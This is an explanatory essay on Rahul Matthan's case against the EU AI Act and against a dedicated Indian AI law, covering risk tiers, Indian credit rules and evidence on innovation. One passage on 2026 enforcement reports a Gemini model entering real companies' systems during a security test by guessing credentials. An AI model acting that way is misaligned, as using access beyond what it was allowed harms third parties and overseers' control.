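# Rahul Matthan's Criticism of the EU AI Act and of Regulating AI in Advance

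## What the EU AI Act requires and what Matthan objects to

Rahul Matthan is an Indian technology lawyer, a founding partner of the firm Trilegal and a columnist for the newspaper Mint. He argues that India does not need an artificial intelligence statute like the one the European Union adopted in 2024. He thinks Indian law already covers most of the harm AI can do, and that existing regulators can handle the technology if they work from a set of broad principles. He has some influence on Indian policy. Law and Other Things' *LAOT Podcast #6*, an interview about his book *The Third Way*, introduces him as someone who helped craft India's privacy laws, and he sat on the committee that drafted the India AI Governance Guidelines, a non-binding framework that the country's IT ministry published in November 2025.

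The Indian government may be moving away from that position. In August 2026, Nadkarni wrote in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that it had begun consultations and drafting work for a dedicated AI law. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) urges India to borrow the EU's design for such a law.

### How the Act works

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. It binds companies directly in all 27 member states. The Act imposes stricter duties for riskier uses of AI, an approach lawyers call risk-based regulation. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

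The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four tiers of risk. The Act bans practices in the top tier, such as social scoring, where an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse because of the rating. Companies may sell high-risk systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, if they meet a long list of conditions. Limited-risk systems are subject to disclosure rules, so that a person talking to a chatbot knows it is a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, counts as minimal risk, and the Act adds no duties. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2025) counts three tiers because it combines the last two.

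Most of the text concerns the high-risk tier, and here the EU reused a method it already applied to medical devices, building materials and toys. Suppose a firm wants to sell credit-scoring software to European banks. The Act calls this firm the provider and the bank the deployer, and it puts most of the work on the provider, before the sale:

- The firm must run a risk-management process. It identifies what the software could do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, both in its intended use and under misuse that a reasonable provider could foresee. It then reduces those risks until it can justify what remains as acceptable.
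- It must govern its data, checking that the records it trains and tests on are relevant and representative, and looking for bias.
- It must write technical documentation and build the software so that it logs events automatically.
- It must design the software so that a person at the bank can understand its output, override it and stop it.
- It must put the system through a conformity assessment, a formal check that all of the above meets the law.

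The provider carries out that last check itself for credit scoring and most other listed uses, but an outside body must do it for some biometric systems. The provider then puts the CE mark, which also appears on toys, on the product and may sell it anywhere in the EU. After that, national market surveillance authorities oversee the system, and the provider must keep monitoring it and report serious incidents.

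The Act states these duties in general terms. Private European standards bodies write the technical detail, and a provider that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply. Kaminski and Selbst call the result a "legal exoskeleton", meaning hard law around a softer body of standards.

The tiers depend on a system's purpose, so they don't suit general-purpose models, such as those that underlie ChatGPT. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of the drafting, lawmakers wrote a separate set of rules for these models. Every provider must document its model, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also test them for "systemic" risks, reduce those risks, secure the models and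 report serious incidents.

The largest fines, for banned practices, are up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those of the high-risk and general-purpose duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. Authorities can also pull a system off the market. In October, AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) raised the doubters' question of whether the rules will protect Europeans, and the EU based its answer on those powers.

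Much of this does not yet apply, but eight of the nine bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, took effect in December 2026. The general-purpose duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them since August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

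The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. That May, EU lawmakers agreed to delay them, largely because the technical standards were late (Rai, 2026, *World's Biggest AI Rulebook Is Already Being Rewritten*). The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. The firm in the example above therefore has no legal obligation yet to take any of the steps described, and the high-risk rules have no track record to assess.

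### Two distinctions that are easy to run together

Ex ante regulation sets rules that a company must meet before it sells or uses a product. Ex post regulation applies after harm occurs, through liability, penalties or corrective orders. The high-risk tier is mostly ex ante. The Act does little to help injured people get compensation, and Kaminski and Selbst note that it contains no individual right of redress. Europeans must seek compensation under other laws. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025, but the EU had already widened its general product liability rules to cover software, as Financier Worldwide's *Risks and responsibilities* explains.

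The other distinction is between horizontal and sectoral regulation. A horizontal law covers a technology across all sectors, while under sectoral oversight the existing regulator of each field supervises AI in that field. In India, the central bank would supervise AI in lending and the telecoms regulator would supervise AI in telecoms. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that both had begun to set out the risks they saw.

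Whether regulation is horizontal or sectoral is independent of whether it is ex ante or ex post, though people who dislike the EU model often treat "horizontal" and "ex ante" as one package and "sectoral" and "ex post" as the alternative. The EU's product liability rules are horizontal and ex post. Drug regulation is sectoral and ex ante when a regulator must approve a medicine before anyone can buy it. In June 2026, India's Supreme Court published draft regulations that would forbid courts from using AI to decide bail, sentences or the outcome of cases. The draft is also sectoral and ex ante, because it prohibits these uses in advance but only in the courts. Sahdev (2026), in *Supreme Court AI rules*, complains that Indians get no such protection when an algorithm rejects their loan application or their CV.

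India also has binding rules specific to AI, though it has no AI law that applies across sectors. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* describes duties on deepfakes and other synthetic media that have applied to online intermediaries since 20 February 2026. Platforms must meet these duties whether or not a deepfake has harmed anyone.

Matthan objects mainly to the horizontal statute. He is much less consistent about whether regulation should come before or after harm occurs. In 2023 he wanted sector regulators to take corrective action before harmful effects spread too widely. In the same column he warned against holding developers personally liable for behaviour they could not foresee in their systems, though liability is the classic ex post tool. His case against a horizontal law would still allow ex ante duties within a sector, such as a central bank requiring lenders to test their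 credit models before using them.

### The proposal Matthan described and the law the EU passed

Matthan described the European rules most fully in 2023, when they were still a proposal. He wrote that the Commission had set out its plans for high-risk systems in "excruciating detail", which he attributed to Europe's general caution about new technology. The table compares the features he picked out with the text the EU adopted a year later.

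| Matthan's description, 2023 | Adopted text, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Constant, repeated evaluation of risks | Kept |
| Training data free of errors | Softened: free of errors "to the best extent possible" |
| Audit trails | Kept, as automatic logs and technical documentation |
| A European AI Board | Kept, with a new AI Office inside the Commission |
| Fines of up to 6% of global turnover | Up to 7% for banned practices, 3% for most other breaches |

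Matthan's 2023 description was accurate for the 2021 draft, which required data sets to be "free of errors and complete", a standard that no large collection of real records could meet. The adopted text requires a serious effort to meet that standard, judged against the system's purpose, so his description no longer applies.

The adopted Act raises the maximum fine for banned practices from 6% of turnover in the draft to 7%, but lowers the maximum for data governance failures from 6% to 3%. For a company that sells credit-scoring software and avoids the banned practices, the largest possible fine over bad training data therefore fell by half as a share of turnover.

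The rules added for general-purpose models bear most directly on Matthan's criticism. In 2023 he complained that the European proposal, like the American blueprint he discussed beside it, tried to fix known problems with algorithms, such as discrimination learned from human data and misuse of personal information. He argued that generative AI behaves in ways its makers do not expect, and that rules drawn from past experience would miss this. The objection is slightly surprising from a critic of regulating in advance, because it faults the EU for looking backwards. It was a fair criticism of the 2021 text, but it fits the adopted Act less well, because the providers of the most powerful models must now look for risks that do not depend on any single intended use. Lawmakers did respond to the gap, though it is uncertain whether the providers' tests will find the unexpected behaviour he had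 in mind.

His remark about European caution also needs some qualification. Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, alongside protecting health, safety and rights. Kaminski and Selbst think it a mistake to read the law solely as an expression of the precautionary principle, the idea that one should avoid actions that might do grave harm even when the science is uncertain. The Act replaces a possible 27 sets of national rules with one, and a product that complies can circulate throughout the EU. The rules could still cost more than they bring in.

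### What he wrote, and when

Matthan has not published one sustained critique of the Act. His views come in short passages, scattered over several years of columns on other subjects as well:

- 2018: in *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of the Horse*, he takes up an American judge's argument that general legal principles can deal with new technologies, three years before the Commission proposed the Act.
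- 2023: he describes the Commission's proposal and recommends that India follow the United Kingdom, which planned to issue non-statutory principles for existing regulators to apply.
- 27 November 2024: Mint runs *Our legislative frameworks must adapt to the rise of AI*, with a summary line that calls for "tight controls against major harms".
- 11 December 2024: in *A New AI Law*, he names the EU's legislation and sees no need for "a brand-new AI Act" in India.
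- 15 January 2025: in *The Report on AI Regulation*, he agrees with an Indian government report that existing law is enough, but objects to the "Western risk-focused approach" behind its reasoning.
- 12 November 2025: in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation*, he welcomes the guidelines he helped to draft.

Matthan comes closest to addressing the Act directly in his December 2024 column, but he gives the EU only a few lines. He mentions it as a jurisdiction that has acted on calls for new legislation, and he worries about the "coercive power" of the Brussels Effect, the tendency of EU rules to become the standard for governments and companies elsewhere. He thinks it more likely than not that Indian regulators will feel compelled to consider the same path. He does not criticize specific provisions of the Act. In his January 2025 column, he argues that rich countries can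 do without some of AI's benefits while India cannot. This argument plainly applies to the Act, but he refers to the Global North and never names the EU.

The columns are also in tension with each other. In 2023 Matthan expected AI to make many existing regulatory frameworks redundant, and he called a traditional approach to liability misplaced. By December 2024 he held that existing provisions cover "pretty much any harm" that AI makes worse. The two positions can be reconciled by arguing that a statute aimed at known harms would duplicate existing law and one aimed at unknown harms would be guesswork, so there is no good time to pass one. That argument would be stronger than the one in either column, but Matthan does not make it in them.

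Matthan's December column rejects an AI Act but asks for changes to existing statutes, above all a copyright exception that would let developers train models on published works. In July 2025, in *Joined at the hip*, he argued that AI will reshape the legal system as the Industrial Revolution did. Since 2018 he has consistently preferred general law, amended where necessary, to a new code for one technology. The Commission, by contrast, justifies the Act by arguing that existing legislation "provides some protection" but is insufficient, partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system decided against them, and so cannot tell whether it treated them unfairly.

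## Whether AI needs a law of its own

The Commission thinks existing law leaves people exposed to AI, and Matthan thinks it mostly does not. He gives his reasons in *A New AI Law*, the column that Mint published in December 2024. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legislators usually describe a wrong in general terms, without naming the tool that someone uses to commit it.
2. The harms people attribute to AI are wrongs of these familiar kinds, such as forgery and defamation.
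3. So existing law already reaches them, and what the authorities lack is skill. India should teach its regulators what AI makes possible and train them in new forensic techniques, including the use of AI to detect AI.

In one of Matthan's two cases, somebody uses AI to make a voice recording or video of a person saying things the person never said. Matthan calls this impersonation and says it violates the Information Technology Act of 2000 and is a crime under the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that replaced India's colonial-era penal code in 2024. If it damages the person's reputation, it is also defamation. He gives no section numbers here, but both statutes punish "cheating by personation", in section 66D of the IT Act and section 319 of the code, and both apply whether or not the offender used AI. A deepfake that cheats nobody might not fall under these sections, though some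 such deepfakes would still be defamation.

The other case is a fabricated clip that makes members of one caste or community appear to insult another. Section 196 of the code makes it a crime to promote enmity between religious, racial or regional groups, including by electronic communication. Matthan's argument works well here, because the offence is the same whether the clip came from a camera or an AI model.

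Britain's response to deepfakes offers some support for relying on existing law. Deccan Herald's *The deepfake dilemma* reports that when AI-generated intimate images spread on X, UK authorities applied existing offences on sharing such pictures without consent, and X quickly restricted the content. India's government wanted further rules for deepfakes and added the platform duties of February 2026. But it made them under the IT Act, so Matthan could count them as an adjustment to an old statute.

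Both of Matthan's cases involve a culprit who means to deceive or inflame and a victim who will probably find out. He then extends his conclusion to "misleading advertising, election interference, forgery or bias", but cites no provision on bias and gives no example of it. Bias is the item on his list least like those two cases. A lender can end up with a biased model without anyone intending it, and the applicants it rejects may never learn why.

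### The law of the horse

Matthan takes his argument from Frank Easterbrook, an American federal appeals judge. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) recalled a dean of the University of Chicago's law school who was proud that it offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Courts hear many cases about horse sales, horse kicks and prizes at horse shows, but Easterbrook thought students learn more by studying contracts and torts generally. He wanted lawyers to develop a sound law of intellectual property and then apply it to computer networks. He added that lawyers' predictions about technology are usually wrong, and that legislators make the most mistakes when technology is "galloping forward".

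That last point supports Matthan, but most of the lecture is about a narrower subject, property and copying. Easterbrook did not think existing law was especially good, and he doubted that anyone knew the right length for a patent. His remedy was to make property rights clear, and to create them where there were none, so that people could bargain. This suits an author and a publisher, but it does much less for loan applicants who don't know that a model has marked them down, because they have nothing to bargain over.

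Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who was in the audience, published a reply three years later, *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999). He argued that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and "architecture", meaning the way the physical world is built. Online, software takes the place of architecture, and many legal protections depend on features of the physical world that software can remove. In one of his examples, a shop guard writes down your name and an employee follows you around, timing how long you look at each item. You would notice this and could leave, but a website can do it all without your noticing. A rule that relies on the customer's consent then stops protecting anyone, even though its wording is the same.

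Lessig's example shows a gap between Matthan's premises and his conclusion, though Lessig was not arguing for any particular statute. A law may be general enough to cover a new technology and still depend on whether victims can see what is happening to them.

Matthan once made a similar case. His December 2024 column mentions an earlier one about Easterbrook, and in August 2018 he had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same lecture. A government task force had recommended that the legal provisions governing users of AI should apply equally to autonomous machines. Matthan called this "a page out of Easterbrook's book" and doubted that it was right. If a self-driving car injures someone, under existing law whoever is in control is responsible, but the passenger controls nothing, and the victim can't sue the car because it is not a legal person. Blaming the programmer is also hard, since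 the software makes its decisions in a "black box" and nobody can trace the harm to a particular line of code. He concluded that India would need a new and perhaps "bespoke regulatory framework for AI". For uses such as criminal sentencing, he wanted decisions that people could explain, even if the software became less accurate. He ended by suggesting that this might be a case for developing a law of the horse after all.

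Matthan therefore came to prefer general law only after 2018, and his 2024 column does not explain why he changed his mind or answer the black-box argument. One way to reconcile the two columns is to note that they deal with different harms. In 2018 he was worried about unintended harm, where it is hard to find someone to hold responsible. The cases he works through in 2024 involve a wrongdoer who uses AI as a tool. General law works much better against deliberate wrongdoing than for accidents, and biased lending is usually closer to an accident.

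### A lender whose model rejects one group

Suppose a private lender in India uses a model trained on old repayment records to decide who gets a personal loan. The model rejects most applicants from one religious community. It has no data on religion, but it relies on postal codes and employers closely associated with that community. Rejected applicants can't see the pattern because each sees only their own refusal.

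Their protection under Indian law depends on whether the lender is a bank. In its *Guidelines on Fair Practices Code for Lenders* (2003), the Reserve Bank of India told banks not to discriminate by sex, caste or religion, and to give small borrowers written reasons for refusing a loan. In 2007 it extended the requirement to give reasons to every loan and credit card application. When it published a draft consolidation of its conduct rules for banks in October 2025, it described the exercise as "as-is", which suggests that it meant to keep these duties. The guidelines do not mention any technology, and they apply whether a bank uses a model or a branch manager to assess applications. They are good evidence for Matthan's claim about bias, though he does not cite them.

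Many Indians borrow from finance companies that are not banks, which have a separate code. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued it as part of a set of directions, last updated in July 2026. The general fair practices code in those directions forbids discrimination only on the ground of disability, and it does not require companies to give reasons for refusing a loan. Companies must publish their approach to grading risk and let customers take a dispute to the next level of management, but an applicant who does not suspect a problem is unlikely to use either measure.

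Other Indian laws add little:

- The constitutional guarantee of equality mainly binds the state, so it is a weak tool against a private company.
- The data protection act of 2023 requires a firm to keep personal data complete, accurate and consistent when it uses the data for decisions about people. The lender's data may be perfectly accurate.
- The Consumer Protection Act can govern AI when a customer would regard the system as a product or service, according to Chandan, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *TMT 2025*. It is doubtful whether someone the lender refused counts as a customer.

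Going by the wording of these rules, Matthan is largely right about banks but wrong about finance companies. The central bank could close that gap without an AI Act by copying two sentences from one code into the other, which would fit his general approach.

A harder problem would remain, and it affects banks too. A lender may give every rejected applicant a true written reason, such as "insufficient credit history", without any of them learning that the model treats their community worse. Someone would have to compare thousands of decisions to discover that, and the two codes do not expressly require the lender to do so. Matthan's forensic training would help an inspector investigate, but only after someone had begun to suspect the lender.

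Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the company that builds the model will have to check its data for bias even if no one has complained. The Indian rules described above contain no comparable duty. Article 26 requires the lender to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them, and Article 86 lets a refused applicant ask what part the system played in the decision. But the Act relies on other EU laws to prohibit the discrimination itself, and a careless firm that assesses its own compliance could miss the bias.

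The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law older than the AI Act, already gives Europeans some protection against automated credit scoring. Perkin describes the leading case in *One Year on from Schufa and MEITY*, an essay published by the Indian think tank Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy. A bank rejected a woman's application because of a score from Schufa, Germany's largest credit rating agency. Schufa refused to show her the algorithm behind the score, and she went to court. The case was legally difficult because Schufa only supplied the score, while the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, partly because a bad score so often led to a refusal. People in her position can therefore contest the result and have a person review it. In February 2025 the court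 added that a credit agency must give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Perkin thinks the ruling is too broad and concludes, much as Matthan does, that AI "does not necessarily require sweeping new legislation". The case shows that judges can apply an older law to an AI system. But the GDPR already had an article on automated decisions, and India's data protection act has no equivalent. Existing law may be enough in Germany but not in India, so Matthan needs to show what the Indian statutes contain, but he doesn't do this for bias. Unlike the applicants in the example above, the claimant also knew that a score had counted against her.

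### The Indian case for a European-style law

Several Indian writers want a European-style law. Three of their pieces appeared before Matthan's December 2024 column, so they are not replies to it, but some of their arguments bear on his premises.

Singh and Giridhar (2024), of the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, come closest to contradicting him in *From Brussels to New Delhi*. They argue that because India has no baseline standards, companies have no legal duty to disclose that they use AI or to aim for accurate and non-discriminatory outcomes, and that this leaves people "without recourse". That is too sweeping, given the central bank's old guidelines, but it fairly describes much of what a finance company's customers face, and the bank guidelines do not require disclosure of AI either. Singh and Giridhar want standards on transparency, explainability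 and accuracy for all AI models. They also criticise the EU Act, noting that it bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but allows it in migration and law enforcement. They infer that the risk tiers reflect political context as well as potential harm.

Pattanaik also disputes that existing law is enough, using a case from the state of Telangana. A widow in Hyderabad lost her family's subsidised rice because a government computer system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. The system removed thousands of families from the scheme, and they had to prove that they were poor enough to qualify. According to Pattanaik, no law required an official to explain the decision or review it. Matthan's list of crimes doesn't cover the widow's case, because officials trusted a bad match and nobody forged anything or impersonated anyone.

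Pattanaik also objects to relying on the IT Act because a single ministry can write and withdraw rules under it without a vote in Parliament. In March 2024 the ministry told companies to get government permission before releasing "unreliable" models, then withdrew the requirement about two weeks later. Matthan's column discusses whether old statutes cover new harms, but not who writes the rules under those statutes.

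Kumar (2024), a former defence secretary, mostly recommends a design for regulation in *Regulation.ai@India* and does not argue that existing law fails. He proposes three levels of risk. Outside professionals would assign each application to a level before anyone deployed it, and regulators would examine the riskiest ones in detail. This is stricter than the EU's reliance on self-assessment. He also wants every AI system to keep an audit trail of its decisions. This matters for Matthan's plan to train investigators, because even skilled investigators can't examine records that nobody kept, and ensuring that companies keep them requires a rule made in advance. Otherwise Kumar's position is fairly close to Matthan's, since he wants sector-specific standards and no new inspectors.

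*Intelligent regulation*, a December 2023 editorial in Business Standard, praises the Act's risk tiers and its attempt to define AI in a way that would fit future systems. It urges India to legislate "along these lines", mainly because AI spreads instantly across borders and the major economies need a consensus. The editorial offers little beyond this recommendation and does not discuss what Indian law already covers.

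Bar and Bench's *Between Brussels and Washington, can India script its own AI destiny?* takes a middle position. It recommends independent audits and human oversight for AI in policing, credit scoring and welfare, but would add these duties to existing laws and avoid a "giant standalone AI law" for now. This would address the biased lender without the statute that Matthan opposes.

In *The European Union A.I. Act 2024*, a paper for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, Yadav (2025) praises the Act for setting clear priorities and for keeping its stricter duties for uses that could do severe harm. But he thinks its categories are vague and that some of its bans deal with speculative dangers, such as subliminal manipulation through brain-computer interfaces. The second criticism is a little harsh, because the Act bans manipulative techniques and mentions such interfaces only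 as a way of delivering them.

Yadav's more interesting complaint is that the Act treats harm as a definite event. Some harms build up slowly, as when a social media feed gradually polarises its users, and no single incident is serious enough to count. The complaint applies more strongly to Matthan's alternative, since the criminal provisions he relies on require somebody to have committed a particular act. Yadav says that a final judgement on whether the Act works must wait for impact assessments.

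### The Brussels Effect and India

Matthan predicted that the Brussels Effect would probably force Indian regulators to consider the EU's approach. They are now considering a law of some kind. According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, the IT minister said in October 2026 that AI's risks warranted one. There is much less evidence that European pressure is the reason they are doing so.

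When S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, explained the change in July, he named the EU among the models India was studying. But his example of how thinking had moved was the United States, once the loudest opponent of regulation, which had begun to control access to certain frontier models (IANS, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026). *India's AI Reckoning* (Tiwari, 2026) also attributes the shift to American restrictions and to UN findings on safety standards, while advising India to study the EU's law. The minister's own reason, which Nadkarni quotes, was that the world of AI is "very different" from the one in which Parliament passed the IT Act. That reason is unrelated to the EU and comes close to denying Matthan's first premise.

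Other countries have not taken a common approach either. The United States and Britain declined to sign a joint statement on "inclusive" and "ethical" AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Japan passed an AI law without penalties that year. South Korea moved closer to the European model. Its comprehensive law, which took effect in January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses, though its fines are small. Most countries in the Global South have only non-binding frameworks, according to a 2026 index that Pattanaik cites. The EU has postponed its own high-risk rules. Matthan's 2024 statement that many countries were following the EU's example looks exaggerated.

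European ideas have still reached India. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the IT ministry's 2023 blueprint for a new Digital India Act referred to the "regulation of high-risk AI systems" before the EU had adopted its own law. The Indian writers who admire the EU Act want to borrow parts of it and change others. They seem to find its design persuasive, whereas Matthan feared coercion.

Coercion is more plausible for companies. The Act applies to foreign providers if people in the EU use their systems' output, so an Indian firm that sells credit-scoring software to European banks will have to comply whatever India decides. It may then find it cheaper to sell the same version at home. Yadav doubts that the Act will spread as the GDPR did, because the leading AI developers are almost all American or Chinese and may delay releasing their models in Europe. Nobody can properly test either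 prediction for high-risk systems until the Act's duties for those systems begin to apply.

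## Whether the Act came too early and holds back innovation

Even if existing law leaves gaps, the EU may have filled them too early. Matthan has made three arguments that bear on this, though he does not combine them into one case. In 2023 he wrote that lawmakers who regulate known problems will miss what AI does next, and that liability for unexpected behaviour would make developers stop work. In January 2025 he added that India needs AI more than rich countries do and should accept more risk to get it.

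### Whether lawmakers can foresee what AI will do

In a 2023 column, Matthan described generative AI as adaptive, because it draws inferences its developers never foresaw, and autonomous, because it makes decisions nobody intended. He criticized the European proposal as backward-looking, whereas critics more often complain that the Act burdens companies before their products have hurt anyone. He wanted regulators to step in sooner, while harms were still "at the margin".

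This argument is hard to reconcile with his 2024 view that existing law is enough. If rules drafted in 2021 could not anticipate AI, an Indian statute from 2000 was even less likely to. Matthan could answer that a ban on cheating doesn't require foresight because it covers methods nobody has invented yet. But the Act's duty to identify and reduce foreseeable risks is also fairly general.

General-purpose models are a good test of whether the Act came too early, because the drafters did not expect them and they did not fit tiers based on a system's purpose. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how the European Parliament rewrote the text in June 2023 and then argued over it with several member states until a 36-hour session in December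 produced a compromise.

Critics think this shows that the EU legislated too soon. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, writes in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that the risk-based approach "collapsed" and that no AI law can be future-proof. "Collapsed" is too strong, since the duties for uses such as credit scoring survived alongside the general-purpose rules. Erixon reports in *Should the EU Pause Its AI Act* that Gabriele Mazzini, who drafted the original proposal, also thinks lawmakers rushed in the new rules.

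Gstrein and colleagues see the same episode as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, in which elected lawmakers set limits instead of leaving the technology to a few powerful companies. The new rules also require less foresight from lawmakers than the 2021 draft did, because providers of the most powerful models have to look for systemic risks themselves.

EU lawmakers did have to guess which models would be dangerous, and they settled on those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Gstrein and colleagues find that number oddly precise next to the vague criteria around it. The think tank Bruegel warned in *The European Union AI Act* that smaller models are not necessarily less risky. The Commission can change the criteria without a new law, but Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, points out that this flexibility creates uncertainty for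 investors, who may fund a product on the assumption that it is not high-risk and then see the Commission add it to the high-risk list. Matthan's broad principles would create similar uncertainty, because a sector regulator could change its reading of them after a company had invested.

Schrepel favours adaptive regulation, in which lawmakers design rules to be revised as evidence comes in. He would have the Act require the EU to revise it if, for example, the number of reported incidents or small companies' compliance costs passed a set level. Matthan would probably like the idea, but it depends on companies reporting data from the start, which is itself an ex ante duty.

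The Act's general-purpose rules faced their first enforcement test in 2026, when the Commission sent inquiries to AI labs about incidents involving their models, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar incidents, as Soares (2026) recounts in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. These incidents resemble the autonomous behaviour Matthan described. Soares found legal experts doubtful about how far the Commission's powers extend. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) adds that scientific advisers want stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use.

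Lawmakers wrote these duties without knowing about such incidents, and the Commission can now use the duties to investigate them, which counts against Matthan's argument. But the duties did not prevent the incidents, and the EU has these duties partly by luck, since the Act would probably have passed without them if OpenAI had released ChatGPT two years later.

Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026) defends the Act but concedes a related weakness. Most of the Act's duties depend on a system's intended purpose, so they can miss harmful uses that nobody expected, such as apps that produce fake nude images. The EU banned those apps only after they had proved harmful, which is the pattern Matthan complained of.

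### Whether liability would make developers stop

Matthan also argued in 2023 that developers would shut down further development if the law made them personally liable for emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody programmed into a system. The AI Act does not impose such liability, since it gives injured people no claim for damages, and the EU withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability. Meyers notes that the Act's duties for high-risk systems only require a provider to deal with risks it can reasonably reduce, until the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider that does this has not broken that rule if its system still behaves unexpectedly.

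The EU's product liability rules come closer to what Matthan feared, since a software company may have to pay for a defect even if it was not careless. The company is generally not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict that defence. The rules also apply mainly to manufacturers, and an employee who wrote the code would not normally be liable.

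Some European critics share Matthan's doubts about foresight but reach the opposite conclusion about liability. Verfassungsblog's *Europe and the Global Race to Regulate AI* (2023) questions whether legislators can anticipate the future of a general-purpose technology. It opposes comprehensive risk assessments at the development stage and proposes ex post liability instead, because companies that expect to pay for harm have a reason to improve their data and make their systems safer.

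Liability can stop development or only carelessness, depending on the rule. Careful developers have little to fear if they pay only when they ignored a risk they could have found. Matthan's worry is more realistic if developers must pay for every unforeseen harm, though insurance could spread some of the cost. Without ex ante duties or developer liability, the victim usually bears the loss, unless a regulator steps in first. Meyers regrets that the EU dropped its liability directive, because clear rules could have defined what each company in the chain was responsible for.

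Raghuram Rajan, a Chicago economist and former governor of India's central bank, makes a deterrence argument that fits the Act better. In his 2025 Chicago Booth essay, *AI Doesn't Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation*, he argues that Europe burdens young firms with compliance costs before the technology's potential is clear. He thinks developers need room to make mistakes, and that even sandboxes, small trials under a regulator's supervision, could hide benefits that appear only when many people use a product.

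However, Rajan does not recommend simply waiting. He argues that by the time the United States acts, an industry is rich enough to shape the rules, as crypto companies have done. Europe, he says, acts while a new industry is still small, so the established firms threatened by that industry dominate the debate and push for heavy rules. He would like the United States and Europe to keep regulating differently, and thinks the greatest danger may be that one of them exports its rules. Matthan has the same worry about the Brussels Effect.

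### What the Act costs and whether it deters investment

No company has yet had to meet the high-risk duties, so the figures in circulation for their cost are forecasts. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 to bring some systems into compliance, and of up to 17% on top of development costs. A large software company could absorb that more easily than a start-up with one product. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) found that seven of 15 surveyed practitioners (47%) spent less than ten hours a month on regulatory obligations such as the AI Act and the GDPR. But most of their organisations were still in the early stages of preparing, so the hours may rise.

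In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) tried to measure the effect on innovation by counting applications to the European Patent Office for core AI technologies, such as neural networks. They compared the average for 2016–20 with 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act. Applications rose by 98% in the EU, 79% in the United States and 102% in the rest of the world.

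Patenting clearly did not collapse, but this is weak evidence about the Act's effect. The comparison includes only one later year and ends three years before the Act became law. The EU was also funding digital research and chips, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of that funding from those of regulation. When they compared the EU with a weighted mix of other countries, the EU did slightly better than expected, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

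The same authors also examined why the EU spends a smaller share of its economy on research and development than the United States does, using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. Regulation, measured by an OECD index of general product market rules, accounted for 1.7% of the gap, with a margin of error that included zero. Fragmented capital markets accounted for 51% and the mix of industries for 48%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the factors overlap. This is some evidence against blaming European regulation as a whole for Europe's lag, but it does not isolate the effect of an AI law.

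Bruegel points out that Europe's lag predates the laws people blame for it. Europe's share of global high-tech research spending fell from 22% in 2003 to 18% in 2013, before the GDPR or the AI Act. Between 2013 and 2024, private AI investment was $471 billion in the United States, $119 billion in China and around $50 billion in the EU. China also has strict and frequently changing AI rules, yet Bruegel puts its best models just two months behind American ones. The Act therefore cannot have caused most of the gap, though it could still widen it. A sector short of capital may also be less able to absorb a new fixed cost.

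Some figures lend some support to the Act's critics. In Crunchbase, a database of companies, the number of new AI start-ups in the EU fell relative to the United States after April 2021. However, the data run to 2023, so they include the start of the American boom that followed ChatGPT. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) finds that AI venture capital in the 27 member states had not exceeded its 2021 level by 2025. But 2021 is a high baseline because it was an exceptional year for venture capital in general.

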